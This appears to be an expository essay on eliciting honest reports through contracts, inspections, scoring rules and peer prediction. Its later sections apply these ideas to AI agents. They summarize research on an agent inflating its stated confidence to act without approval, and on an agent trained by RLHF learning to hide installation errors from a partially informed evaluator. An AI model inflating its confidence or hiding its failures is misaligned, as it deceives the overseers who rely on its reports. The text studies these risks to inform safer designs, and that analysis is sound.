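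Suppose a firm will earn 20, 60, or 100, each with equal probability, and an investor needs to receive 40 on average after paying 3 for each verification. One contract gives the investor 70% of the firm's income. The firm would like to underreport its income, so the investor has to verify every report except the highest, at an average cost of 2. Under a debt contract, the firm instead owes a flat 51.50. If it says it can't pay, the investor verifies this and takes the 20. The investor still receives 40 on average but verifies only one report in three, and the firm keeps the 1 that this saves.

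The firm's payment must be the same for every report the investor doesn't verify. Otherwise, the firm would always send the unverified report with the lowest payment. The payoff shares discussed earlier are therefore less attractive when the principal has to pay to learn the payoff.

Random checks can be cheaper still. Suppose the principal in the shipping case can inspect a product for a fee before it ships. If the principal ignored the agent and inspected everything, its expected payoff would be 7 minus the fee, so inspection would be worthwhile only if the fee were below 6. With a penalty of 16, the principal needs to inspect only one in five of the products the agent calls sound. Since 70% of products are sound, it pays the fee for 14% of products, and the scheme is worthwhile for any fee up to almost 43.

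With a larger penalty, the principal can inspect even less often, and a penalty of 396 makes one inspection in a hundred enough. If nothing limits the penalty, the principal has no best policy, because it can always raise the penalty and inspect less. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) proves a similar result for a principal that uses inspections to reward effort. That principal can always save money by promising a larger reward with a smaller probability. A best contract does exist if the payment after an inspection can't exceed the payment without one.

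If the principal can't inspect at random, the cost of checking may use up the whole benefit. Garbuz and colleagues describe an agent whose effort costs it 1 and produces a result worth 2. The principal can distinguish this result from a worthless one only by paying 1 for an inspection. The result is worth 1 more than the effort costs, but the principal gains nothing because it has to pay for both the effort and the inspection.

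### Whether the principal will actually check

These schemes depend on the principal's promise to inspect. If the promise works, every report is honest, so inspections cost money and uncover no lies. The principal would then rather skip them, but an agent that expects this will start to lie.

If the principal can't commit to an inspection rate, then in equilibrium the agent lies just often enough to make inspection worthwhile. Suppose inspection costs 2 and saves the principal 20 when it finds a flaw. The principal is willing to inspect at random only if 10% of the products reported as sound are flawed, which happens when the agent lies about 26% of flawed products. The principal's expected payoff is then about 5.44. If it could commit to inspecting one in five "sound" reports, its expected payoff would be 6.72.

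*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) finds the same pattern in a model with a continuous range of states, where the agent always wants the principal to take a higher action. Detection improves the principal's payoff only if some lying occurs. In the best equilibrium for the principal, the information from inspections is worth exactly what they cost, and all the net benefit comes from the lies they deter. This also explains the payoff of 5.44 in the shipping case, where the principal is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting but still does much better than the 1 it would get without inspections.

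In this model, the only penalty for lying is the action the principal takes after catching the lie, so it matters what an inspection reveals. If it reveals the true state, a liar with a middling product is treated just as it would have been had it told the truth, so it has nothing to lose by lying. If it reveals only that the claim was false, the principal assumes the product is probably bad, because in equilibrium the agents with the worst products are the ones that lie. An agent with a middling product therefore prefers to make a vague but true statement, which the principal doesn't inspect. Sadakane and Tam conclude that, at the same cost per inspection, the principal can do better by learning only whether the claim is true than by learning the true state.

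### Agents that bear a cost for lying

An agent may also be averse to lying, whether or not it gets caught. If this aversion makes a lie as bad for the agent as losing x, the condition for honesty becomes dP + x ≥ G. An agent with x = 4 would be honest in the shipping case even with no penalty and no chance of detection, so an aversion to lying can deter the lies that fines can't.

Kartik et al. (2007) list several possible sources of the cost of lying, including the effort of fabricating evidence, legal penalties, and moral constraints. They take this cost as given, whatever its source, and study how it affects communication. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) finds that agents typically exaggerate, no matter how high the cost is.

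In Crawford and Sobel's budget model, suppose the manager, whose bias is b, loses k(m − t)² for reporting m when the true state is t, in addition to its usual loss. If reports have no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the manager always overstates the state by b/k. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, every report is 0.05 too high. The principal knows this, subtracts 0.05, and learns the state exactly. The manager does not deceive the principal, but it still exaggerates and bears the penalty because the principal would subtract 0.05 from an honest report too. If reports have an upper limit, managers in the highest states run out of room to exaggerate, and the principal can no longer tell those states apart.

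Lying costs can therefore make reports informative without making them true, if the principal knows b and k. If k were really 0.5, the manager would overstate by more than 0.05, and the principal's correction would be too small.

There is good evidence that many people are averse to lying. In 2019 Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 experimental studies in which participants typically saw a random outcome in private, such as a die roll, and earned more by reporting a higher number. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even though in most cases nobody could tell whether an individual had lied. Their behavior best fits a desire both to be honest and to appear honest. But these were people playing for modest sums, and the results give no reason to assume that agents without those motives are also averse to lying.

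### Contracts for agents of uncertain honesty

Hafalir and Menzies (2022), in *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs*, ask how an employer should pay a worker who dislikes lying. The worker chooses whether to work hard, which the employer can't observe, and then says whether they did. If the worker dislikes lying more than working hard, the employer can pay a fixed wage to anyone who claims to have worked hard, and the claim will be true. If the worker dislikes lying less than working hard, the employer also has to pay more for good results than for bad ones.

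For example, suppose effort costs the worker 10 units of satisfaction and raises the chance of a good result from 20% to 80%. The worker values money by its square root. The employer's cheapest contracts that secure both effort and an honest declaration are:

| Worker's cost of lying | Pay after a good result | Pay after a bad result | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100 | 100 | 100 |
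| 4 | 144 | 4 | 116 |
| 0 | 278 | 0 | 222 |

Raising the cost of lying from 0 to 4 nearly halves the wage bill, so the employer would be willing to pay for a small amount of honesty. But a worker who seems dishonest can earn more than one who seems honest, so workers may have a reason to seem less honest than they are. If the employer knows how lying costs vary across workers but not each worker's own cost, it may choose a contract under which some of them lie.

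Incentives may also weaken the honesty they are meant to supplement. Hafalir and Menzies assume that offering performance pay signals distrust and so lowers the worker's cost of lying. The employer then has to make pay depend even more on results. In the example, if the lying cost of 4 falls by a tenth of the gap between the square roots of the two payments, it drops to 2.8 and average pay rises from 116 to 123. They motivate the assumption with changes in banking culture before the 2008 financial crisis. If it holds, an employer can't add penalties to existing honesty and expect the full benefit of both.

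### Writing the cost into an AI system's goals

The designer of an AI system may be able to set the penalty for lying. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of five separate utilities. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off future options, and doing the assigned task.

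The truthfulness utility is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie lowers it by 2. A lie might raise the caution utility by at most 1 and the task utility by at most 2B, where B is the largest absolute value the task utility can have. If w₃, w₄ and w₅ are the weights on truthfulness, caution and the task, the agent will never lie to improve caution or the task if 2w₃ > w₄ + 2Bw₅. For example, with B = 10 and weights of 22, 21 and 1, a lie reduces the weighted truthfulness utility by 44 and raises the other two by at most 41 in total. This is the earlier condition that x be at least G, where the designer sets x and limits G.

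Truthfulness ranks below the first two utilities, so the weights alone would not stop the agent from lying if lying were the only way to stay under human control. In the one-round game that Nayebi analyzes, this conflict doesn't arise, and the optimal agent satisfies all the safety requirements at once.

The harder problem is giving a real system these utilities. Nayebi proves that if an agent has learned them imperfectly, its probability of lying or violating another safety requirement is at most a constant times the error. But this error is the largest in any situation, plus an allowance for imperfect planning. A learned measure of truthfulness could be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few cases, and an agent that maximizes it would have a reason to seek those cases out. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining challenge is to train the utilities on data that covers enough situations.

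The definition of truthfulness also allows unhelpful reports. An agent that says nothing scores +1 because it has said nothing false. An agent that is 90% sure a product is sound would expect only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from saying so, and would expect a higher score by staying silent or describing only what it observed. In the shipping case, an agent that never lies but privately wants to ship could stay silent about a flaw, and a principal that ships by default would ship the product. The principal can prevent this by treating silence as a report of a flaw. An agent that knows its product is sound will then say so, and only agents with flawed products will have reason to stay silent.

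## The case for scoring reports against outcomes or other reports

A penalty for false statements works poorly when the agent is unsure, because even an honest best guess will sometimes be wrong. The principal can instead ask for a probability and pay the agent by a proper scoring rule, which on average pays the most for an honest forecast.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the agent reports a probability r that a product is sound, and the principal later learns the product's condition whether it ships the product or fixes it. Under the quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, the agent loses k(1 − r)² if the product is sound and kr² if it is flawed. The principal chooses the scale k. An agent that believes the probability is p expects to lose

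p × k(1 − r)² + (1 − p) × kr² = k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so reporting r costs the agent k(r − p)² more than reporting p. With k = 100, an agent that is 70% sure expects to lose 21 if it reports 0.7 and 25 if it reports 0.9. The principal can add a fixed payment to cover the average loss without affecting these incentives. The extra loss grows with the square of the error, so small misreports cost the agent very little. An error of 0.1 costs 1, and an error of 0.01 costs only 0.01.

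Many other rules have the same property, and each comes from a convex curve, one that never bends downward. Each report fixes two payments, one for a sound product and one for a flawed one, so the agent's expected payment from that report is a straight-line function of its belief p. If the agent always picks its best report, its expected payment at each p is the height of the highest line, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex.

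The argument also works in reverse. We can start with any convex curve G(p) and assign each report r the straight line that touches the curve at r. The agent then receives G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the product is sound and G(r) − rG′(r) if it is flawed. These lines never rise above the curve, so an agent with belief p can't do better than reporting p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report is strictly worse. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, credit this characterization to John McCarthy and Leonard Savage.

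For the quadratic rule, G(p) is −kp(1 − p), and the gap at p between the curve and its tangent at r is k(r − p)². A curve that bends more sharply penalizes misreports more heavily. The logarithmic rule scores the agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its curve bends most sharply near 0 and 1, so it penalizes false certainty most heavily. An agent that gives an event probability 0 takes an infinite loss if the event happens.

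Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, show that the same argument covers any single agent whose expected payoff from each report is a straight-line function of its private information. This includes a buyer who reports how much an item is worth to them. They also show that no such rule can reliably elicit some summaries of a belief, such as the shortest range that has a 90% chance of containing the cost of a repair.

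### When the agent cares about the decision

In the shipping case, the agent gains 4 when the product ships, in addition to its score. Shipping is worthwhile for the principal if the product is at least two-thirds likely to be sound, so suppose the principal ships whenever the agent reports a probability of at least 2/3.

An agent with a belief p below 2/3 can get the product shipped by reporting 2/3, which costs the agent k(2/3 − p)² on average. With k = 100, this is less than 4 whenever p is within 0.2 of the threshold, so every agent with a belief between about 0.47 and 0.67 reports 0.67. The worst products that ship this way cost the principal 6 on average.

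Raising k narrows this range but never eliminates it. The range is √(4/k) wide, so reducing it from 0.2 to 0.02 requires k = 10,000. The agent could then lose almost 10,000 on one forecast, even though the private gain at stake is only 4.

The principal could also drop the threshold and ship each product with a probability equal to the agent's report. Every agent would then overstate by only 0.02, except where the report reaches its limit of 1. But the principal would ship about half of the products that have a 50% chance of being flawed, and lose an average of 5 on each.

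*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a more direct solution, cancelling the agent's stake in the decision. The principal pays a proper score minus whatever the agent gains from the principal's decision, so only the score influences the report. In this example, the principal subtracts 4 whenever the product ships. Boutilier proves that when the principal knows the agent's stake, every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The agent doesn't need to know how the principal makes decisions, as long as it trusts the principal to subtract the right amount.

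But if the agent expects the principal to ship without a report, it would rather stay silent and keep its 4. To persuade it to report, the principal has to add 4 to every payment. In effect, the principal then pays 4 for each product it fixes and nothing extra for each one it ships. In general, the principal may have to pay as much as the largest difference in value to the agent between any two decisions. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts whose interests are already close to the principal's or whose stakes are small.

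Paying a flat 4 for each reported flaw failed earlier because it worked only if the agent's private gain was exactly 4. Adding a score makes the payment much more robust. Suppose the agent knows the product's condition for certain, and k is 5. If its real gain is 4.50, calling a flawed product two-thirds likely to be sound brings it a net 0.50 but lowers its score by 2.22. If its real gain is 3.50, calling a sound product just under two-thirds likely to be sound avoids a net loss of 0.50 but lowers its score by 0.56, so the agent does better by being honest in both cases.

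An agent that is unsure of the product's condition can still gain from small distortions near the threshold. With k = 100 and a real gain of 4.50, it overstates its belief when that belief is within 0.07 of the threshold, and the principal loses an average of 2.1 on the worst products that ship, instead of 6. Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each of the agent's stakes to within δ, the agent cannot gain more than 2δ by misreporting. The agent is also most tempted to misreport near the threshold, where a wrong decision does the least harm.

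### The credibility trilemma

The same conflict arises when an AI agent can act without human approval only if it reports enough confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) models an agent that chooses an action, states the probability that the action will succeed, and may act alone if that probability meets a threshold. Its reward combines a proper score for the stated probability with a bonus for acting alone. Like the shipping agent, it overstates its confidence under the quadratic rule whenever the bonus exceeds k times the square of the gap between its belief and the threshold.

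The three properties in the trilemma are helpfulness, calibration and autonomy. A helpful agent always chooses the most valuable action, a calibrated one always states its true probability of success, and an autonomous one always meets the threshold. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can have all three if, on some tasks, the most valuable action has a probability of success below the threshold.

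The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. On such a task, a helpful and calibrated agent chooses the most valuable action and states its true probability of success, which is too low for approval. Any two of the properties are compatible, since the agent can ask for permission, overstate its confidence, or choose a safer but less useful action.

In its usual, weaker sense, calibration means that events an agent calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. An agent can be calibrated in this sense and still have the other two properties. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks, it can state 0.8 every time, clear a threshold of 0.75 and pass any audit that checks only averages, but its statements wouldn't help the overseer tell hard tasks from easy ones.

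The paper also shows how a principal can make good decisions despite inflated reports. In the shipping case with k = 100, the principal can raise the threshold from 0.67 to 0.87. Agents with beliefs between 0.67 and 0.87 now report 0.87, and for those with lower beliefs, exaggerating that much isn't worthwhile. As a result, the principal ships only the products worth shipping. This requires k to be at least 36, because the principal can't demand a report above 1. The principal must also know the agent's stake. If the agent gains 9 from shipping instead of 4, it will report 0.87 even when its belief is only 0.57.

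Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to get honest reports, and both give up some autonomy. One is to bind the agent to report honestly and hand difficult tasks to a competent delegate, though they assume someone can enforce this. The other is to have a separate system state the probability and to reward it only for accuracy. That system has no incentive to exaggerate, but it needs as much information about the action's chances as the agent that chose it.

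The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. For each task, it sampled up to 32 answers and calculated a confidence for each from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. A program then picked the answer with the highest total reward, which combined a reward for accurate confidence with a bonus for confidence that cleared a threshold. With no bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average squared error of the confidence. With the largest bonus, the error was 41% higher than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's real accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program made no selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

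This is weak evidence about how AI agents behave. The selection program had the right answers and maximized the reward directly, so the models never chose to exaggerate. The results confirm that optimizing such a reward favors inflated numbers, which the algebra already implies. It is still unknown whether a model trained on the reward would learn to inflate its confidence.

### Forecasts for actions the principal does not take

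So far, the principal has learned the condition of every product. In many decisions, though, it sees only the result of the action it takes, which creates a problem even when the expert has no stake in the decision. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm modeled an expert who forecasts each action's chance of success and a principal who takes the action with the highest forecast. They proved that under this decision rule, or any other that doesn't randomize, no payment rule makes an honest report of all the forecasts strictly better for the expert than every other report.

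Suppose two experts agree about the action the principal will take but disagree about one it will reject. Either can submit the other's report without changing the decision or the odds of success. If one report scored higher on average, both experts would submit it, and one of them would be lying. To avoid this, the scoring rule must give both reports the same average score, so neither expert does better by being honest about the rejected action.

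The principal can still make the expert strictly prefer honesty about the action the principal takes by selling the expert shares in the result, as described earlier. For example, if the expert forecasts that the action will succeed with probability r, the principal can pay 2r − r² if it succeeds and −r² if it fails. With a single expert, this may be enough.

When several experts revise a shared forecast in turn and each earns the improvement in the score, as in a prediction market, an expert can still profit from misreporting. Suppose the current forecasts are 0.8 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 2, and the last trader believes the true figures are 0.8 and 0.75. Correcting the second forecast to 0.75 earns nothing, because the principal will still take action 1. If the trader instead reports 0.81 for action 2, the principal takes that action, though it is the worse one, and the trader profits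 because 0.81 is much closer to the true figure than 0.3 was.

Randomizing solves the problem for a single expert if the principal also scales up the payments for unlikely actions, as described earlier. Chen and Kash show that a strictly proper rule exists whenever the principal gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the expert reports.

The less often the principal takes an action that looks bad, the less it loses by randomizing, but the more the expert could lose. If the principal ships 1% of the products it believes are flawed, it loses an average of 0.2 for each product it believes is flawed. Scaling up the payments to match turns a score with a maximum loss of 100 into one with a maximum loss of 10,000. If the principal ships only 0.1% of these products, its average loss falls to 0.02, but the expert could lose 100,000. The principal must also take the bad action when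 chance selects it, since otherwise the expert has no reason to forecast its outcome honestly.

Choosing the action at random isn't enough to make traders report honestly in a market with several experts. In an example from Chen and Kash, the principal chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecasts, which are 0.8 and 0.7. The next trader agrees with both forecasts. But under a payment rule that would be strictly proper for a single expert, this trader does best by changing both to 0.75, which removes the difference the principal needs to compare the actions. In a 2014 paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues found market rules that avoid this, again by randomizing over all actions and scaling the payments.

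### Scoring one report against another

Sometimes the principal never observes an outcome, such as when it wants to know whether a restaurant was pleasant or an essay well argued. If several agents have related information, the principal can score each agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this method, known as peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

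Suppose two inspectors examine a product separately, and the principal will never learn its condition. Each sees signs that the product is sound or signs that it is flawed, and these signs are right 80% of the time. As before, 70% of products are sound. The scheme works as follows:

1. The principal calculates what each inspector should expect of the other. Both see good signs with probability 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.46, and a given inspector sees them with probability 0.62. An inspector who sees good signs should therefore think there is a 0.46/0.62 = 74% chance that the other did too. For one who sees bad signs, the chance is 42%.
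2. Each inspector reports "sound" or "flawed".
3. The principal converts each report into a forecast of the other inspector's report. "Sound" becomes a 74% forecast that the other will say "sound", and "flawed" becomes a 42% forecast.
4. The principal scores this forecast against what the other inspector actually said, using the quadratic rule.

If the other inspector is honest, an inspector who sees bad signs believes there is a 42% chance that the other will report "sound". Falsely reporting "sound" enters a prediction of 74% instead, which lowers the inspector's expected score by k(0.74 − 0.42)², or about 10.3 when k = 100. This outweighs a private gain of 4 from shipping, and any k above about 39 would be enough to do so.

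But truth is not a dominant strategy here. The principal can distinguish an inspector who saw good signs from one who saw bad signs only because they expect different reports from the other inspector. If the other inspector always says "sound", an inspector expects the same payment for a given report whichever signs they saw, so no payment rule can make them strictly prefer the truth in both cases. The same is true of every scheme that relies entirely on other agents' reports.

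Always saying "sound" is also an equilibrium. If the other inspector does so, an inspector loses 6.7 by saying "sound" (a 74% forecast) and 33.5 by saying "flawed" (a 42% forecast). Both inspectors prefer this equilibrium to honesty, which loses them 21.1 on average. Always saying "flawed" is another equilibrium, with a loss of 17.7. If both inspectors gain when the product ships, they have another reason to always say "sound", which they can do without looking at the product.

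Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh suggested a way to make empty agreement unprofitable in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). The principal has the inspectors examine many products and rewards them according to how much more often their reports match on the same product than on different products. Inspectors who always say "sound" match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Honest inspectors match 68% of the time on the same product and 53% on different products, so they are rewarded for a difference of 15 percentage points. However, inspectors can earn more by coordinating on something irrelevant. If both say "sound" only when the serial number is even, they always match on the same product but match only half the time on different ones, so they are rewarded for a difference of 50 points.

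### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the principal to know how likely each observation is and how the agents' observations are related. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) gets this information from the respondents themselves. Each one answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

- The information score is log(x/y), where x is the share of respondents who gave the same answer and y is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean). It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.
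- The prediction score rewards accurate predictions of the shares through a logarithmic scoring rule. The principal multiplies it by a positive weight α.

The first part encourages honesty because people's opinions affect what they expect others to think. Someone who sees good signs takes them as evidence that many others saw good signs too. They therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, because it includes predictions from people who saw bad signs.

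Suppose a large number of inspectors examine the same product and all report honestly. If it is sound, 80% of them say "sound", while the average prediction for that answer is only 66%. If it is flawed, 80% say "flawed", and the average prediction is 49%. The information scores, using natural logarithms, are:

| Answer | Score if the product is sound | Score if the product is flawed | Expected score after good signs | Expected score after bad signs |
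|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.19 | −0.86 | 0.09 | −0.47 |
| "Flawed" | −0.42 | 0.48 | −0.33 | 0.15 |

Honesty is the better choice after either kind of sign, so even an inspector in the minority has no reason to change their answer to match the majority. The principal doesn't need to know the 70% or the 80%, but the theory assumes that the respondents start with the same beliefs and update them correctly, and that there are enough respondents.

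Truth-telling is again only an equilibrium, but it compares better with the uninformative equilibria than it does under basic peer prediction. If everyone says "sound" and predicts that everyone else will, the information score is log(1/1) = 0, while honest inspectors average 0.11. Prelec proved that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected information score than truth-telling does. The prediction score reduces this advantage, because respondents who all give the same answer predict the shares perfectly, while honest ones lose 0.11 on average. Honesty therefore earns a higher total score only if α is below 1, and then only by (1 − α) × 0.11. Respondents who all want the product to ship could easily gain more than that by agreeing to call it sound.

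### Using correlated information to make honesty cheap

Honest inspectors lose 21.1 on average under the peer prediction scheme, but the principal can refund this without weakening their incentives. If it adds 19.1 to the payment for each "sound" report and 24.4 to the payment for each "flawed" one, an honest inspector expects to break even after either kind of sign. An inspector who falsely reports "sound" still loses 15.5 on average, and one who falsely reports "flawed" loses 5.1. In this equilibrium, the principal gets honest reports and pays nothing on average.

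Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea for auctions in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). A seller normally has to leave bidders some profit, because only they know what the item is worth to them. Crémer and McLean showed that if the bidders' values are correlated in the right way, the seller can take the entire profit on average while keeping honest bidding a dominant strategy.

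For example, suppose each of two bidders values an item at 10 or 20 with equal probability, and their values match 80% of the time. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding honestly is a dominant strategy. A bidder who values the item at 20 profits by 10 when the other values it at 10, which happens 20% of the time, so their expected profit is 2. A bidder who values it at 10 expects no profit.

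The seller now requires each bidder to accept a side bet before the auction. The bidder pays 2.67 if the other bids 20 and receives 0.67 if the other bids 10. A bidder with a value of 20 expects to pay 0.8 × 2.67 − 0.2 × 0.67 = 2, which is their entire expected profit from the auction. A bidder with a value of 10 expects to pay 0.2 × 2.67 − 0.8 × 0.67 = 0. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect their side bet, so honest bidding remains dominant once they have entered. The seller's average revenue rises from 14 to 16, which is the item's average value to the bidder who values it most.

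With more possible values, bidders with different values must have sufficiently different forecasts of the others' values. For the dominant-strategy version, the forecast that goes with one value can't be a weighted combination of the forecasts that go with other values. The seller also has to know these forecasts precisely, and the bidders must be willing and able to risk losing money. The possible losses grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If the two bidders' values match only 51% of the time, the payment when the other bids 20 rises from 2.67 to about 125, for an item worth at most 20.

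## The case that incentives cannot reach what the principal cannot check

Every scheme so far that makes honesty strictly better than lying pays the agent according to something the principal eventually sees, such as a profit, an outcome or another agent's report. A skeptic can object that this leaves out the reports for which the principal most needs an expert, which are the ones it can't check itself. An agent that wants to lie will choose lies that leave no trace. If a lie leads to the same observations as an honest report, the principal has to pay the same for both, and raising the payment raises it for both equally.

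### Two states that look the same

Suppose that in the shipping case a flaw never shows after a product ships, and that a repair doesn't reveal whether there was anything to fix. The principal then sees only the agent's report and its own decision. Let b be the bonus for reporting a flaw, and let g and h be what the agent privately gains from shipping a flawed product and a sound one, respectively.

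- An agent with a flawed product gets b from the truth and g from a lie, so it is honest only if b is at least g.
- An agent with a sound product gets h from the truth and b from a lie, so it is honest only if b is at most h.

Honesty in both states therefore requires a bonus between g and h. If both gains are 4, the only such bonus is the flat 4 considered earlier, which leaves the agent indifferent. Paying by lottery makes no difference to an agent that cares only about its average payoff. Shipping only some of the products that the agent calls sound lowers both limits in the same proportion. Repeating the deal doesn't help by itself, because a lie that the principal can never detect has no later consequences for the agent.

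But payments can work without any inspection if the agent itself gains more from shipping a sound product than a flawed one. Suppose it gains 4 from shipping a flawed product and 6 from shipping a sound one, perhaps because satisfied customers bring it more work. Any bonus between 4 and 6 for reporting a flaw then makes honesty strictly better than lying. With a bonus of 5, an agent with a flawed product gets 5 from honesty and 4 from lying, and an agent with a sound product gets 6 from honesty and 5 from lying. The principal's expected payoff is 7 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5.

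No bonus works if the agent gains more from shipping a flawed product than from shipping a sound one. It might gain 6 from a flawed product and only 4 from a sound one because it has to do the repairs itself. A bonus that made it report truthfully would have to be at least 6 and at most 4. If the principal offers 5 anyway, the agent lies in both states, so the principal ships all the flawed products, sends back all the sound ones, and loses 9.5 on average.

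The principal has to know whether the agent benefits from telling the truth or from lying, and the reports may not reveal this. If 30% of products are flawed, an agent that always lies will report flaws in 70% of them, which the principal might notice. If half were flawed, truthful and lying agents would report flaws equally often. With more than two states, the same comparison between truth-telling and lying gives a condition for every cycle of possible lies.

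The skeptic's argument holds only if the principal can detect neither lie, reporting a flaw that doesn't exist or hiding one that does. If repairs reveal whether a product was flawed, the principal can make honesty strictly best for the agent by paying only for confirmed flaws, even if flaws in shipped products never show. If those flaws show occasionally, a large enough penalty works in principle.

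### Sharing a payoff when losses stay hidden

Giving the agent a share of the payoff fails sooner than a penalty does. The 20% share in the shipping case worked because every shipped flaw reduced the payoff the two parties divided. Suppose instead that a shipped flaw shows with probability d. When it doesn't show, the damage still happens, but nobody traces it to the product, and the principal's accounts record a success worth 10.

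An agent that lies about a flawed product gains 4 plus its share s of the recorded payoff, which averages 10(1 − d) − 20d = 10 − 30d. The lie is therefore worth 4 + s(10 − 30d), compared with 0 for the truth. If d is above 1/3, the recorded payoff from a lie is negative on average, and a share of 4/(30d − 10) removes the incentive to lie:

| Chance that a shipped flaw shows | Average recorded payoff from a lie | Share needed for honesty | What the principal keeps |
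|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 0.20 | 5.60 |
| 0.75 | −12.5 | 0.32 | 4.76 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 2.00 | Not possible |
| 0.2 | +4 | None works | Not possible |

Below a detection probability of about 0.49, paying for honesty leaves the principal with less than the 1 it could expect by ignoring the agent and shipping everything. Below 1/3, a larger share makes lying more attractive. With d = 0.2 and a share of 0.2, the agent gains 4.8 from each lie, instead of the 4 it would gain with no share. Every product ships, and the recorded payoff averages 8.2, more than the 7 that honest reports would produce. The true average is 1, so the principal loses 0.64 after paying the agent 1.64.

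The principal can correct the accounts by exaggerating the losses it sees. With d = 0.2, it would have to record each visible flaw as a loss of 140 instead of 20 for the average to be correct. A 20% share then works again, but the agent pays 28 when a flaw shows. In effect, the principal has added a penalty to the share, so it needs a good estimate of d and an agent with enough to lose.

The agent may also be able to lower d by disguising the flaw so that it shows less often. With a share of 0.8, a lie is worth 0 to the agent at d = 0.5 and 2.4 at d = 0.4. Concealment raises the recorded payoff, so an agent with a larger share gains more from it.

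The unreadable instructions in the insurance example pose a related problem. Chen shows that if they carry no fee, the operator gains from producing more of them exactly when the average charge it avoids exceeds the value of a completed action plus the cost of the failure. If the charge is 100, the action is worth 60 and the failure costs 10, the operator gains 30 each time. The fee works because the insurer can see that an instruction was unreadable, whereas a product with a hidden flaw looks the same to the principal as a sound one.

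### Evaluators who see part of what happened

When the agent is an AI system, what the principal sees can also affect what the agent learns to do. Many developers train these systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of results, software uses their choices to estimate how much they value each result, and the developer trains the system to score well on that estimate. If the evaluators see everything that happened and their errors follow a known pattern, enough comparisons determine which behavior is best.

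Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what happened. In their model, an evaluator forms a belief about the rest and judges each result by its average value under that belief. Standard training then maximizes how good the system's behavior looks to the evaluator instead of how good it is. Compared with the behavior that is truly best, this can go wrong in two ways:

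- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the system's results by more on average, and its behavior looks better.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the results by less, but the system achieves less because it gives something up to make a good impression.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The adviser comes away better informed from a less useful meeting.

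The paper proves that if the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, training that settles on the wrong behavior must lead the evaluator to overestimate the trained system more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. How good a behavior looks equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a worse system can look better than the best one only if at least one of these errors differs in its favor.

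In their example of deceptive inflation, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program, CUDA. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log. A hidden failure is slightly worse for the evaluator than a visible one, say by 1. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

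Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The value of each behavior, and how it looks to evaluators who are more or less suspicious of a silent log, is:

| Agent's behavior | True value | Apparent value if the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely | Apparent value if the evaluator thinks it is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
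| Doesn't try | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

Training with the less suspicious evaluator teaches the agent to hide its errors. Honest logging is the agent's better strategy only if the evaluator is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log hides a failure. An evaluator who is 80% sure still prefers a silent log to an error message, because the error message definitely means a failure. If hiding a failure were no worse than the failure itself, any doubt would make hiding the better strategy.

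Suspicion causes problems too. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver, for a value of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would give this behavior an apparent value of −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors showing has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so the agent learns overjustification, attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

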